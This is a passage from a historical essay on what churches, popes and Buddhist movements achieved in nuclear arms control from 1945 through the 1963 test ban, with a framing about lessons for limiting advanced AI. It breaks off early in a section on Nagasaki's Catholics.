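# What Faith Communities Achieved and Failed to Achieve in Nuclear Arms Control, and What It Suggests for Advanced AI

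## Nuclear weapons, religious bodies and how influence can be shown

Nuclear arms control is the effort of states to limit, reduce or abolish nuclear weapons by agreement. The need for it dates from August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and became pressing after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Governments negotiated the agreements, while churches, Buddhist movements, popes and religious campaigners tried to influence them from outside, mainly in the United States, Europe and Japan. Many of them wanted abolition and some wanted only limits on numbers or targets, but many believers thought the weapons necessary. Whether these efforts changed anything is of some interest today because people who want limits on advanced artificial intelligence are also looking for allies.

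Nuclear weapons have not been abolished. In November 2026, the president of the UN General Assembly warned that more than 12,000 warheads remain (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). Religious campaigners may still have helped bring about smaller changes, such as a ban on some tests or the cancellation of a particular missile.

### Deterrence, first use and targeting

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. During the Cold War, for example, a Soviet leader considering an attack on Chicago had to expect to lose Moscow in return. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review Fact Sheet* (2022) still describes deterring nuclear attack on the United States, its allies and its partners as the "fundamental role" of American nuclear weapons. The threat works only if the other side believes it, but carrying it out would kill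 millions of people after deterrence had already failed. Religious writers have therefore argued for decades over whether a government may threaten an act that would be wrong to carry out.

First use means using nuclear weapons before the other side does, as NATO might have done by answering a Soviet tank invasion of West Germany with nuclear shells. A University of Illinois glossary of nuclear terms lists this option as part of "flexible response", the policy NATO followed from the 1960s. The option remained after the Cold War. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Security Benefits of a No-First-Use Policy* (2018), a campaigning fact sheet, the United States reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional, chemical or biological attack by Russia, China or North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security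 Assurances* records that the American government considered a no-first-use pledge again in its 2022 review and rejected it.

Counterforce targeting means aiming nuclear weapons at military forces, such as missile silos, while countervalue targeting means aiming them at cities and industry. Some theologians welcomed counterforce as the more humane choice. But silos are small and numerous, so the policy gives a government reason to build more weapons and more accurate ones. Bases also lie near towns, and fallout drifts. By most analyses, according to the University of Illinois glossary, the end result of a war would differ little between the two policies.

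### The just war criteria

Christian thinkers mostly judged these doctrines by the just war criteria, a set of moral tests for war. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Harvest of Justice is Sown in Peace* (1993) lists them. Before going to war, a legitimate public authority must have a just cause and the right intention. The injustice its side has suffered must clearly outweigh the injustice suffered by the other side. The authority must have exhausted peaceful means, success must be probable, and the good it expects to achieve must outweigh the expected destruction. Further tests govern the fighting itself, and two of these were central to the nuclear debate.

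One is discrimination, which the bishops call noncombatant immunity and which forbids deliberately targeting civilians. Bombing a city to break its people's morale violates it, but bombing an armoured column does not, even if a stray bomb kills a farmer. The other is proportionality, which requires that the harm not outweigh the good sought. An army that flattens a town to disable one radar station fails that test, even if it aimed only at the radar.

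Nuclear pacifism is the view that no nuclear war could meet these criteria, whether or not other wars could. Its opponents within the churches applied the same criteria and concluded that a nuclear war could meet them. Much of the dispute was therefore about two factual questions, whether a nuclear exchange would stay limited and how many civilians would die in attacks on purely military targets. Clergy had no special knowledge of either, which is one reason their standing with officials depended on the experts they consulted.

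### The agreements

The dates and limits below come mainly from the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, and from the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

| Year | Agreement | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Set out to stop the spread of nuclear weapons; also obliges members to negotiate disarmament |
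| 1972 | SALT I | Capped American and Soviet missile launchers; a companion treaty limited missile defences |
| 1979 | SALT II | Would have held each side to 2,250 long-range missile launchers and bombers; never entered into force |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | Abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| 1991 | START I | Cut each side to 6,000 deployed long-range warheads, with inspections on site |
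| 2010 | New START | Cut each side to 1,550 such warheads, under different counting rules |
| 2017 | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the ban treaty) | Forbids members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons |

Several of these no longer hold. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. New START expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing has replaced it, so no treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. The last three NPT review conferences ended without agreement. The ban treaty has 75 member states and 26 further signatories, allAfrica reports, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Its members closed their first review conference on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Any claim that a religious campaign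 helped achieve a treaty should therefore take into account how long the treaty lasted.

### What religious bodies bring

In *Religious Strategists*, Davidson (1983), an army chaplain who taught at the US Army War College, asked fellow officers why people in charge of national security should care what churches say. He gave two answers. The first was that churches shape the consciences of the people who carry out orders. After the American Catholic bishops published a letter on nuclear weapons in May 1983, Davidson briefed the Army's staff council on it, and the council worried most about whether Catholic soldiers would keep obeying orders that involved such weapons. The second was that military policy needs public consent, and well over half of Americans had some tie to a denomination. Many lobbies can claim to sway the public, but very few can make a general wonder whether soldiers will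 obey nuclear orders.

Religious bodies also have more ordinary assets. A congregation meets every week, whether or not anyone has called a protest, and it has a building, paid staff and a list of members. In a chapter of Smith's *Disruptive Religion* (2014), the sociologist Aldon Morris writes that Black churches gave the American civil rights movement an organised mass base, and that their clergy were largely independent of white society for their income, so an employer could not sack them for marching. Large religious bodies also have members in more than one political party, which makes it harder for a politician to dismiss them as the opposition. Some have members in several countries, and during the Cold War there were Catholics and Protestants in both blocs.

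None of this works by itself. *The multiple roles of religious actors in advancing a sustainable future*, a study of environmental campaigning, notes that a broad but passive membership is hard to mobilise, giving the Church of Norway as an example, and that congregations short of money tend to put their own finances first. Members may also pay little attention to their leaders on this subject. In a survey from the early 2000s, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether religious leaders had influenced their thinking about war. Half of weekly churchgoers reported some influence, but the answers varied by religious group. At least some influence was reported by 58 percent of Black Protestants, 46 percent of white evangelicals (Protestants who stress conversion and the authority of the Bible), 29 percent of Catholics and 18 percent of mainline Protestants (the older and mostly liberal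 denominations, such as Methodists and Presbyterians). Yet Catholic and mainline leaders had been the most critical of nuclear policy in the 1980s. The survey came some twenty years later and relied on self-reports, so it is only weak evidence of how much influence they had.

### Who may speak for whom

The weight of a statement "by the church" can vary greatly from one church to another. In the Catholic Church, the pope teaches through encyclicals (papal letters of high authority), and below him the bishops of each country may issue a joint pastoral letter, a public teaching document. Not every statement in these documents is binding. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) distinguishes universal principles, such as the immunity of civilians, from the American bishops' own applications of them, such as the advice against first use. Catholics are bound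 in conscience by the principles and should seriously consider the applications, but they may weigh the facts differently and disagree with the latter. Bishops of different countries may also disagree with each other. Davidson notes that the West German bishops publicly differed with the Americans over deterrence and first use.

No single leader speaks for all Protestants. The mainline denominations usually decide by vote in an assembly. In 1982, for example, the synod of the Lutheran Church in America backed a nuclear freeze, the proposal that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Such a vote commits a denomination's officials more surely than its members. Many Baptist and independent congregations govern themselves, so, as Davidson explains, a statement from a prominent leader or a coordinating agency does not represent the denomination. Several Southern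 Baptist leaders endorsed the freeze, while Southern Baptists in general continued to firmly support the government's defence policy.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, based in Utah, is organised in nearly the opposite way. Its First Presidency, the church's president and his counsellors, can speak for the whole church without a vote, and members regard the president as a prophet. Japanese Buddhism has no common head. The older sects each have their own leadership, and large lay movements such as Soka Gakkai speak through their presidents, who cannot commit anyone outside the movement.

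### Four kinds of effect

Claims of influence often conflate four effects a campaign can have. It may change policy, meaning what a government decides. It may change elite opinion, meaning the views of officials, legislators, strategists, scientists and leading commentators. It may change public opinion. Or it may change the strength of a movement, meaning how many people it can call on, how much money it has, and whether it still exists five years later. Success in one does not guarantee success in another, and a movement can hold large protests without changing government policy.

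The best evidence of influence on policy is what decision-makers wrote at the time. A minute in which a minister refuses a missile because the churches in the governing party's districts will not accept it would be nearly conclusive. A resemblance between policy and preaching proves very little. In the early 1960s the Methodist theologian Paul Ramsey argued that just war principles required aiming at military forces and sparing cities, and from 1962 American strategy moved the same way. Yet Robert McNamara, who had announced the change as secretary of defense, said in 1985 that he could recall no religious or ethical writing that had influenced him in office. Strategists had their own reasons for the change, chiefly that a threat to destroy every Soviet city over a small attack was hard to believe. McNamara's recollection is weaker evidence than papers from the time, because he may have forgotten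 after two decades and officials like to think that they reason for themselves.

Influence on elite opinion is harder to show, because a strategist who replies to a bishop may not have changed his mind. One has to compare what the same people said, wrote or voted for before and after. A personal sacrifice is stronger evidence. Kermit Johnson, the Army's chief of chaplains, retired a year early so as not to cooperate with President Reagan's nuclear policies, and Davidson attributes the decision partly to the debate among Presbyterians. Endorsements by politicians deserve more suspicion. When Charles Manatt, chairman of the Democratic National Committee, expressed general support for the Catholic bishops' letter in September 1983, he said that he did not fear the label "soft" because the position agreed with public opinion. Perhaps the bishops persuaded him, but he may equally have been following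 public opinion.

A single poll shows almost nothing about what caused public opinion. Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble reported in 1984 that 89 percent of Americans thought an all-out nuclear war could have no winner, but that figure does not show what people had thought five years earlier or who had changed their minds. In those years, some 100 million Americans also watched a television film about nuclear war, and scientists warned that smoke from burning cities might chill the planet. To separate such influences, researchers can ask the same question before and after an event and compare people who were exposed to the message with people who were not. *Religious Elites and Public Opinion* (2009) applies this method to the 1983 letter. Polls suggest that American Catholics turned sharply but briefly against military spending, and that the letter was best received by those most strongly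 tied to their church. The film reached all kinds of households, so it cannot easily explain why the response varied with church ties. However, devout Catholics may have differed from lapsed ones in some other way that mattered.

Movement strength is the easiest effect to count, through membership lists, budgets, local branches and attendance, and the one campaigners most readily mistake for the others. If two similar regions face the same weapon and only one has an active church network, a difference in turnout or staying power is some evidence of the network's effect. NATO's 1979 decision to station new American missiles, the so-called Euromissiles, in several West European countries allowed a comparison close to this one, though the countries differed in much besides their churches.

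A treaty that follows a protest did not necessarily result from it, so anyone claiming that protest changed policy also has to rule out other causes, or at least weaken the case for them. The test ban of 1963 came after years of public alarm about radioactive fallout, but also within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, which had badly frightened both governments. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, traces the SALT talks to the Soviet Union's rough parity in long-range weapons and its new missile defences, and does not mention protest. The omission is weak evidence because the briefing is short, but the two causes it names might well have been sufficient. According to the same office's longer catalogue, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, progress often depended on the general state of American-Soviet relations.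 If a protest movement peaks during a period of tension and a treaty is signed when relations improve, the movement will look effective whether or not it contributed to the treaty.

Judging influence by treaties alone can also understate it. Campaigners may have stopped a deployment, or slowed one until a new government cancelled it, and neither would appear in a list of agreements. Such claims need the same kind of proof as any other, including evidence that officials intended to carry out the plan and some record of why they dropped it.

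## From Hiroshima to the test ban treaty, 1945–1965

### The first condemnations

On 9 August 1945, the day the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Nagasaki, Samuel Cavert sent President Truman a telegram. Cavert was general secretary of the Federal Council of Churches, the main federation of American Protestant denominations. He wrote that many Christians were deeply disturbed because the bomb's destruction was necessarily indiscriminate and its use set a dangerous precedent (*Messages between Cavert and Truman*, 1945). Truman replied that one has to treat a beast as a beast.

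Other protests followed. According to The Baptist Courier's *Hiroshima & Nagasaki remembered by Baptists*, 59 religious and educational leaders signed a statement calling the bombings "an atrocity of a new magnitude". The Federal Council's president, the Methodist bishop G. Bromley Oxnam, issued a warning with John Foster Dulles, a lawyer who chaired the council's commission on peace and later became secretary of state. According to Time's *Doubts & Fears*, they wrote that if a professedly Christian nation felt free to use atomic energy in this way, people elsewhere would accept that verdict.

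Few Americans agreed. A Gallup poll that Time cited soon after Japan's surrender found that 85 percent approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities. By then some of the critics had softened, and Oxnam and Dulles wrote warmly of America's "capacity for self-restraint". The Protestant weekly *The Christian Century* had called the bombing "an American atrocity", but its editor explained that he objected because he did not think it was a military necessity, and that real military necessities were "beyond moral condemnation". The Vatican's newspaper expressed regret over the bomb, but Pope Pius XII told reporters that nobody had authorised the paper's criticism.

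The Federal Council then asked a commission of theologians under Robert Calhoun of Yale for a considered position. Its 1946 report, *Atomic Warfare and the Christian Faith*, called the bombings "morally indefensible". In *Editorial Note* (1946), Reinhold Niebuhr, the most influential American Protestant thinker of the time, mentioned the commission's proposal that American Christians make a gesture of repentance. The same note discussed a fight in Congress over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. Scientists and universities were lobbying for a civilian commission. Niebuhr expected them to lose, but Congress created the civilian commission that summer. The scientists had a bill that legislators could pass, while the theologians had asked the nation for a change of heart, which required no action from any official.

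The churches' condemnation of the bomb weakened early in the Cold War. When Truman decided in January 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb, the Vatican's newspaper endorsed the decision, and the Federal Council's executive committee could agree only on a statement that its members were divided, Time reported. A committee of the new World Council of Churches, acting for 155 churches in 44 countries, called the weapon and the kind of war it stood for "a sin against God", in a statement that Life and Work printed. During the Korean War, a second Federal Council commission, made up of 16 clergy and laymen, concluded that the United States could be justified in using atomic weapons if an enemy used them first, according to Time. Some churches continued to oppose the weapons. The Presbyterian General Assembly had called in 1946 for an immediate end to the manufacture of atomic bombs, and the Presbyterian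 Historical Society's *The nuclear freeze* shows later assemblies pressing for treaties throughout the 1950s, but the American stockpile still grew every year.

### Whether a government may threaten a massacre

By the late 1950s most theologians who wrote about nuclear war agreed that bombing a city to kill its inhabitants was murder, but they disagreed about whether a government could rightly threaten to do it. The argument against the threat starts from the claim that killing innocent people on purpose is always wrong. A government that sincerely threatens cities to deter attack must intend to destroy them if deterrence fails. The intention is conditional, and the government hopes never to act on it. But someone who resolves to kill his neighbour's children if the neighbour ever robs him already has a murderous will, even if he is sure the robbery will never happen. If it is wrong to intend,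 even conditionally, what it would be wrong to do, then deterrence is wrong even if the bombs are never used.

In 1956 the Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic, unsuccessfully opposed her university's proposal to give Truman an honorary degree. She argued in the pamphlet *Mr Truman's Degree* that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder, however many lives it saves. Anscombe was not a pacifist. In her 1961 essay "War and Murder", she complained that pacifists had taught people to see all killing in war as equally wicked, so that anyone who then decided some war was necessary saw no reason to observe any limits in it.

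Niebuhr would not treat the prohibition as absolute in politics. He had given up pacifism in the 1930s and held that justice depends on a balance of power, and that a nation which disarms alone gives power to those that stay armed. In *The Atomic Issue* (republished in 2020), he reported "with something like dismay" that neither abolishing war nor banning the bomb would be easy. By 1952 he was calling the situation tragic. He thought the United States could not give up the threat of using such weapons, but that a war fought with them might leave a world in which it would be better not to be alive. This describes a conscientious official's position rather well, but it gives the official little help in deciding which threats go too far, since almost any threat can be excused as tragic.

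Two other theologians proposed to change what the government threatened. John Courtney Murray, a Jesuit and the leading American Catholic writer on war, argued in 1960 that force remains the last resort in human affairs and that justice might some day require nuclear force. He reasoned that since a limited nuclear war might be necessary, governments had a duty to make it possible, but he said little about how. The Methodist Paul Ramsey supplied the details in *War and the Christian Conscience* (1961) and in a 1963 essay, "The Limits of Nuclear War". He wanted the United States to build up its conventional forces, promise not to use long-range nuclear weapons first, aim those weapons at military forces, and keep as wide a gap as possible between war against those forces and the bombing of cities.

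Ramsey relied on the doctrine of double effect, which allows a person to cause harm he foresees but does not intend, if the harm is not out of proportion to the good. An attack on a missile base may therefore kill nearby villagers if their deaths are no part of its purpose. Ramsey still had to explain what would stop the Soviet Union from attacking American cities, because he conceded that only the threat of losing its own cities seemed to deter it. Part of his answer was that a purely military exchange would kill so many bystanders that no government would risk it. The philosopher Michael Walzer later objected that if the deaths of bystanders are what deters, they are part of the plan rather than a side effect. Anscombe had made a related point about intentions in general, arguing that a servant who holds the ladder for a burglar cannot excuse himself by saying that he only intends to keep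 his job.

Ramsey also suggested that a government might bluff. It could keep weapons able to destroy cities, let the enemy believe it would use them, and privately resolve never to do so. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted that the government would have to keep this resolve secret from the enemy. It would also have to keep it secret from its own forces, because submarine crews and bomber pilots have to be ready to obey. A president who bluffs therefore still needs thousands of subordinates who sincerely intend the massacre, and has to pass the secret to each successor. Ramsey withdrew the suggestion in the 1970s.

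In 1978 the American philosopher Gregory Kavka gave another reply, denying that a conditional intention is always as bad as the act. Someone may form the intention to retaliate in order to make retaliation unnecessary. If this prevents a war that would otherwise kill millions, forming the intention could be right even though acting on it would be wrong. This is the most serious answer to the argument, but it requires that the threat is what prevents the war and that the chance of having to carry it out is very small, and nobody could establish either.

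The nuclear pacifists accepted the argument and concluded that the weapons should be given up. The Quaker American Friends Service Committee had called for immediate unilateral disarmament since Hiroshima. In Britain, Catholic writers who were not pacifists about other wars reached the same conclusion, and Walter Stein published Anscombe's essay and several like it in a 1961 collection. The nuclear pacifists doubted that a nuclear war would stay limited, while their opponents asked what would protect people from Soviet rule without the weapons. The two sides often published together. *The Moral Dilemma of Nuclear Weapons* (Murray, Hartt and colleagues, 1961) included Murray and Ramsey alongside the Quaker Stephen Cary and the military journalist Walter Millis.

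In December 1965 the world's Catholic bishops, meeting in Rome as the Second Vatican Council, issued *Gaudium et Spes*. They called any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities "a crime against God and man himself", and asked people to evaluate war with "an entirely new attitude". A group of bishops led by Philip Hannan, the archbishop of New Orleans, had objected to the chapter on war because they believed American nuclear arms had kept much of the world free. The final text did not condemn possessing nuclear weapons. It noted that many people thought deterrence the best available way to keep a kind of peace, but did not settle whether the threat was moral. The American bishops returned to the question in 1983 and accepted deterrence only under certain conditions.

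### Theologians and strategists

American doctrine moved in Ramsey's direction from 1962, though McNamara recalled no religious influence on it. But many people believed that Ramsey and his colleagues had helped to move the Pentagon away from "massive retaliation", the threat of overwhelming nuclear attack that Dulles had announced in 1954. Ramsey read the nuclear strategists Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn closely and argued with them in print. Providence (2019), a Christian journal of foreign policy, credits his books with starting the revival of just war thinking in both military and religious debate.

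But most of the evidence suggests that the theologians had little influence on the new doctrine. The memoirs and studies of the leading strategists hardly mention them. The doctrine had a well-known secular source in the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the Air Force. RAND analyst William Kaufmann helped draft the speech in which McNamara announced it. The doctrine also suited the Pentagon, which could expect larger budgets from it. Ramsey asked for only one thing that the government did not already want, a promise not to use long-range nuclear weapons first, and he did not get it. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who served in both the State and Defense Departments, wrote in 1986 that the moralists' principles seemed about as relevant to strategists as the tooth fairy is to dentistry. The churches gave officials a respectable justification for the doctrine, though Ramsey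 was dismayed in 1962 that so few fellow Christians wanted to provide one.

### Protest against testing

Nuclear testing was a better subject for a campaign than deterrence because it was already harming people. In early 1954 the American Bravo test in the Pacific had about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb and dropped fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, killing one of them. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified papers, Burr and Montford (2003) count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they damaged health, while its own studies raised doubts about radioactive strontium in food. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout may have caused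 more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

Leaders of the World Council of Churches often called for a halt to nuclear tests, and did so again at New Haven in August 1957. In an editorial the next month, Christianity Today (1957), the main evangelical magazine, replied that the early Christians had preached the gospel and had not offered "survival programs for unregenerate men", and that the church should follow their example. This disagreement about the church's purpose divided mainline Protestants from evangelicals for the rest of the Cold War.

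The largest American campaign was a secular one, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). It first appeared in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent people. Its founders were Norman Cousins, editor of *Saturday Review*, and Clarence Pickett, a Quaker who had led the American Friends Service Committee. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *Looking Back*, the advertisement argued that stopping nuclear tests would end radioactive contamination and offer a place to begin on wider arms control. People could accept this argument without taking a position on whether deterrence was a sin.

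Other pacifists preferred direct action. In 1958 Albert Bigelow, a former naval officer who had become a Quaker, sailed for the American test zone at Eniwetok in the Pacific with a small crew on the ketch *Golden Rule*. The authorities stopped them off Hawaii and jailed them. The anthropologist Earle Reynolds, whose yacht was in Honolulu, then sailed into the zone with his family in their place. The voyages won publicity and recruits, but they did not stop that summer's tests.

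In Britain, Canon John Collins of St Paul's Cathedral chaired the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), founded in 1958. CND wanted Britain to give up its bomb whatever other countries did, and marched every Easter between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. Its supporters hoped the example would encourage newly independent countries to press for general disarmament. Wharton, in *Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff*, thought very few people believed this. In 1960 the campaign persuaded the Labour Party conference to vote for unilateral disarmament, but Labour was in opposition, the next year's conference reversed the vote, and Britain kept its bomb.

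The campaign against testing had more effect, as officials' own papers show. Eisenhower told his National Security Council in May 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that a pause in testing might correct the impression. In April 1958, shortly after the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests, Dulles asked his advisers whether better weapons were worth the "moral isolation" of the United States. He feared losing allies such as West Germany, Britain and Japan, where the *Lucky Dragon* incident had set off a mass petition against the bomb. In August Eisenhower offered to suspend tests, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began a moratorium that autumn.

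These remarks come close to the standard of proof for a claim of influence. But the pressure they describe came from world opinion in general and from Soviet diplomacy, with no sign that churches mattered separately. American Protestant leaders did confront Dulles, who was one of their own. According to Christianity Today's *NCC Conference Urges Recognition of Red China* (1958), 600 delegates from 33 denominations virtually repudiated major parts of his strategy at a conference in Cleveland. But they met in November, after the moratorium had begun. Britain had a further reason to join the moratorium, since Eisenhower had agreed to share weapon designs with it to secure its participation.

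The moratorium lasted almost three years, but the three governments could not turn it into a treaty, mainly because they disagreed about inspections. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted teams to visit suspicious sites, and the Soviets thought the teams would spy. An American error made agreement harder. After a series of underground tests in 1958, the Air Force concluded that explosions were much harder to identify than an international conference of experts had supposed. It had badly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and secrecy kept outsiders from finding the mistake for several years. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the two superpowers set off more than 200 weapons by the end of 1962. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of superpower agreements, classes the moratorium as a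 success that ended in failure.

### A pope, an editor and Khrushchev

The next religious contribution came in October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. A group of Americans and Russians was meeting privately at Andover, Massachusetts, to discuss relations between their countries. Cousins (1971), in *The improbable triumvirate Khrushchev, Kennedy, and Pope John*, recalled that a Belgian priest, Felix Morlion, arrived there at the height of the crisis and telephoned the Vatican. Pope John XXIII offered to propose that the Soviets withdraw their military shipping and the Americans their blockade. Moscow found this completely acceptable. Kennedy welcomed the Pope's help but answered that the real issue was the missiles already in Cuba. The Pope then published a general appeal for restraint that mentioned neither the ships nor the blockade.

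Days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Crisis Magazine's *A War Prevented* argues that the Pope had given him a way to retreat as a man of peace. Khrushchev told Cousins that the appeal had been "a real ray of light", but he was speaking to a visitor from the Vatican and had a reason to be gracious. Kennedy had meanwhile promised not to invade Cuba and had secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Those concessions gave Khrushchev something to show for his retreat and would probably have been enough without the Pope's appeal.

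Through the contact with Rome, Morlion arranged for Cousins to visit Khrushchev in December 1962 on the Vatican's behalf. The Vatican chiefly wanted better conditions for believers and the release of Josyf Slipyi, a Ukrainian archbishop whom the Soviets had imprisoned for 18 years. Before Cousins left, Kennedy asked him to correct any impression that the United States did not want to reduce tensions, and named a test ban as a good place to start. According to Patriyarkhat's reprint of the memoir's second part, Khrushchev at first refused to free Slipyi, predicting headlines about Communist torture. Cousins assured him that the Pope did not want propaganda. Soon after Cousins returned to New York, the Soviet ambassador told him that the archbishop was free. Slipyi's release, a religious goal, is the mission's best-documented success.

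According to the memoir, Khrushchev also said that the two countries should conclude a test ban "right away" and that he would accept reasonable inspection. An earlier record, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, differs slightly. In it, Secretary of State Dean Rusk recorded what Cousins told him after the trip. The published text omits several paragraphs about the Vatican's business, and in the rest the remarks on testing come from a Soviet official named Zhukov, who warned that Khrushchev needed results to defend his policy of seeking agreement with the West. Five days after meeting Cousins, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter proposing a test ban. The two leaders were already corresponding, so Khrushchev may well have written it even if he had not met Cousins.

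Negotiations soon stalled over the number of inspections allowed each year. Khrushchev believed that Kennedy's science adviser had said two or three would be enough, and had persuaded his colleagues to agree to them. The Americans had been asking for eight to ten, and Khrushchev felt cheated. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* shows that in April 1963 the State Department told its ambassador to explain that it had never meant to suggest so few. Kennedy and Rusk turned to Cousins again. After a six-hour conversation with him that month, Khrushchev accepted that the dispute had been "an honest misunderstanding" and said that the next move was Kennedy's.

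John XXIII, who was dying of cancer, published his encyclical *Pacem in Terris* on 11 April 1963. It asked governments to stop the arms race, reduce their stockpiles equally and simultaneously, and ban nuclear weapons under effective controls. Unlike earlier encyclicals, it addressed all people of good will as well as Catholics. Kennedy, the first Catholic president, had taken care in office not to seem guided by Rome, but he said publicly that he had learned from the encyclical as an American. No record from the test ban negotiations shows it changing either side's position. But because the Pope had now recommended talks with Communists, critics found it harder to call such talks un-Christian.

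Cousins next urged Kennedy to give a speech offering the Soviet people an end to the Cold War, and sent a draft to the president's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen. Kennedy delivered the speech at American University on 10 June. American University's *Norman Cousins* names Sorensen as the author, with input from a small group. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, later wrote that the State Department would never have proposed the speech. Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. Negotiators met in Moscow in July and agreed within weeks to ban all tests except underground ones.

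### Why the governments signed

Wittner credits Cousins with a critical role in the treaty. Pietrobon (2016), using secret White House recordings, also calls his role important and overlooked, but concedes that he "played only a small part". The smaller estimate fits the evidence better. Cousins calmed a dispute about inspections, but the governments never settled it. They avoided it by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, which made inspections unnecessary.

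That solution had come from John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and an opponent of the moratorium. In January 1959 he proposed banning atmospheric tests but continuing underground ones, to protect the weapons programme. Dulles told him the idea was politically impossible. Eisenhower offered something close to it that April, and the Soviets refused. Four years later the same bargain became the first nuclear arms control treaty. Campaigners had made fallout intolerable, and the weapons laboratories had found they could avoid it by testing underground.

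Both governments had reasons of their own to agree. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s and was especially worried about China. His advisers hoped that a test ban would slow the Chinese programme or at least isolate China, and they even considered joint military action with the Soviets. Khrushchev worried about a West German bomb and was quarrelling with Mao. Kennedy's negotiator, Averell Harriman, concluded that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. Khrushchev had also asked for a non-aggression pact during the Moscow talks, but according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks, Harriman reported that Khrushchev was ready to go ahead without one. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders and given them a reason to hurry.

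These motives explain why the two governments wanted an agreement better than they explain why it took the form of a ban on tests that spread fallout. Testing underground was expensive, and as late as April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, insisted on testing "in all environments". A government concerned only with China or with Soviet relations might have chosen some other first step. Six years of public alarm had made this one popular. Scientists, mothers of small children, novelists and Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, all contributed to that alarm. Religious campaigners did too, but nobody has found a way to measure how much of it was due to them.

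The religious contribution is easier to see in the fight for ratification. In March 1963, according to The Harvard Crimson, Senator Frank Church of Idaho told students that the Senate would probably reject a test ban that year. Once the negotiators had finished, Kennedy set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, and Cousins directed its campaign. The industrialist J. Irwin Miller, president of the National Council of Churches (the Federal Council's successor), endorsed ratification on security, political, economic and moral grounds. Christianity Today's *Test Ban* (1963) printed his statement alongside others, including one that objected to having a "godless ally". The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

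Public support surely helped produce such a large majority, but the Joint Chiefs could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. They supported it after the White House promised to continue underground tests and improve its monitoring of other countries. According to a 9 September news report in Papers Past, Kennedy also agreed during the Senate debate to assure Congress in writing that American atomic development would continue. The treaty that senators approved was much easier for the armed forces to accept than the one Church had made his forecast about, which might have stopped all tests.

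### What the treaty left undone

The treaty ended American, British and Soviet atmospheric tests, and with them most of the fallout, which was what the public had most wanted. France and China refused to sign and between them exploded more than 70 further weapons in the atmosphere. The treaty did very little to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford conclude that it helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine, and EBSCO notes in its account of the treaty that the number of such tests rose. Most countries agreed to a complete ban only in 1996, and the United States has never ratified it.

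The test ban also took away the campaigners' best argument. Fear of strontium in children's milk had brought in people with no interest in strategy or the ethics of deterrence, and most of them stopped campaigning once the danger receded. The historian Paul Boyer finds that American anti-nuclear activism fell steeply between about 1963 and 1980. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell had already left CND's leadership after a dispute with Collins over civil disobedience. Collins himself resigned in 1964, and the marches shrank. Ethicists and church assemblies continued to debate nuclear weapons. A Presbyterian confession of faith in 1967 urged nations to seek peace "even at risk to national security", but by then the remaining marchers were protesting against the Vietnam War.

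## Japan: Catholics, Buddhists and a religious party in government, 1945–2026

Survivors of the two nuclear attacks on Japan had reasons to campaign besides fallout, and Japan's antinuclear movement outlasted the American and British ones. But the first well-known religious account of the attacks, by a Catholic in Nagasaki, gave believers little reason to protest.

### Nagasaki's Catholics

On 9 August 1945 an American crew found Kokura hidden by cloud and smoke and flew on to Nagasaki. Clouds covered the centre of Nagasaki too, and the bomb exploded about three kilometres to the north, over Urakami, home to Japan's largest Catholic community. It killed about 8,500 of the district's 12,000 Catholics and wrecked their cathedral.

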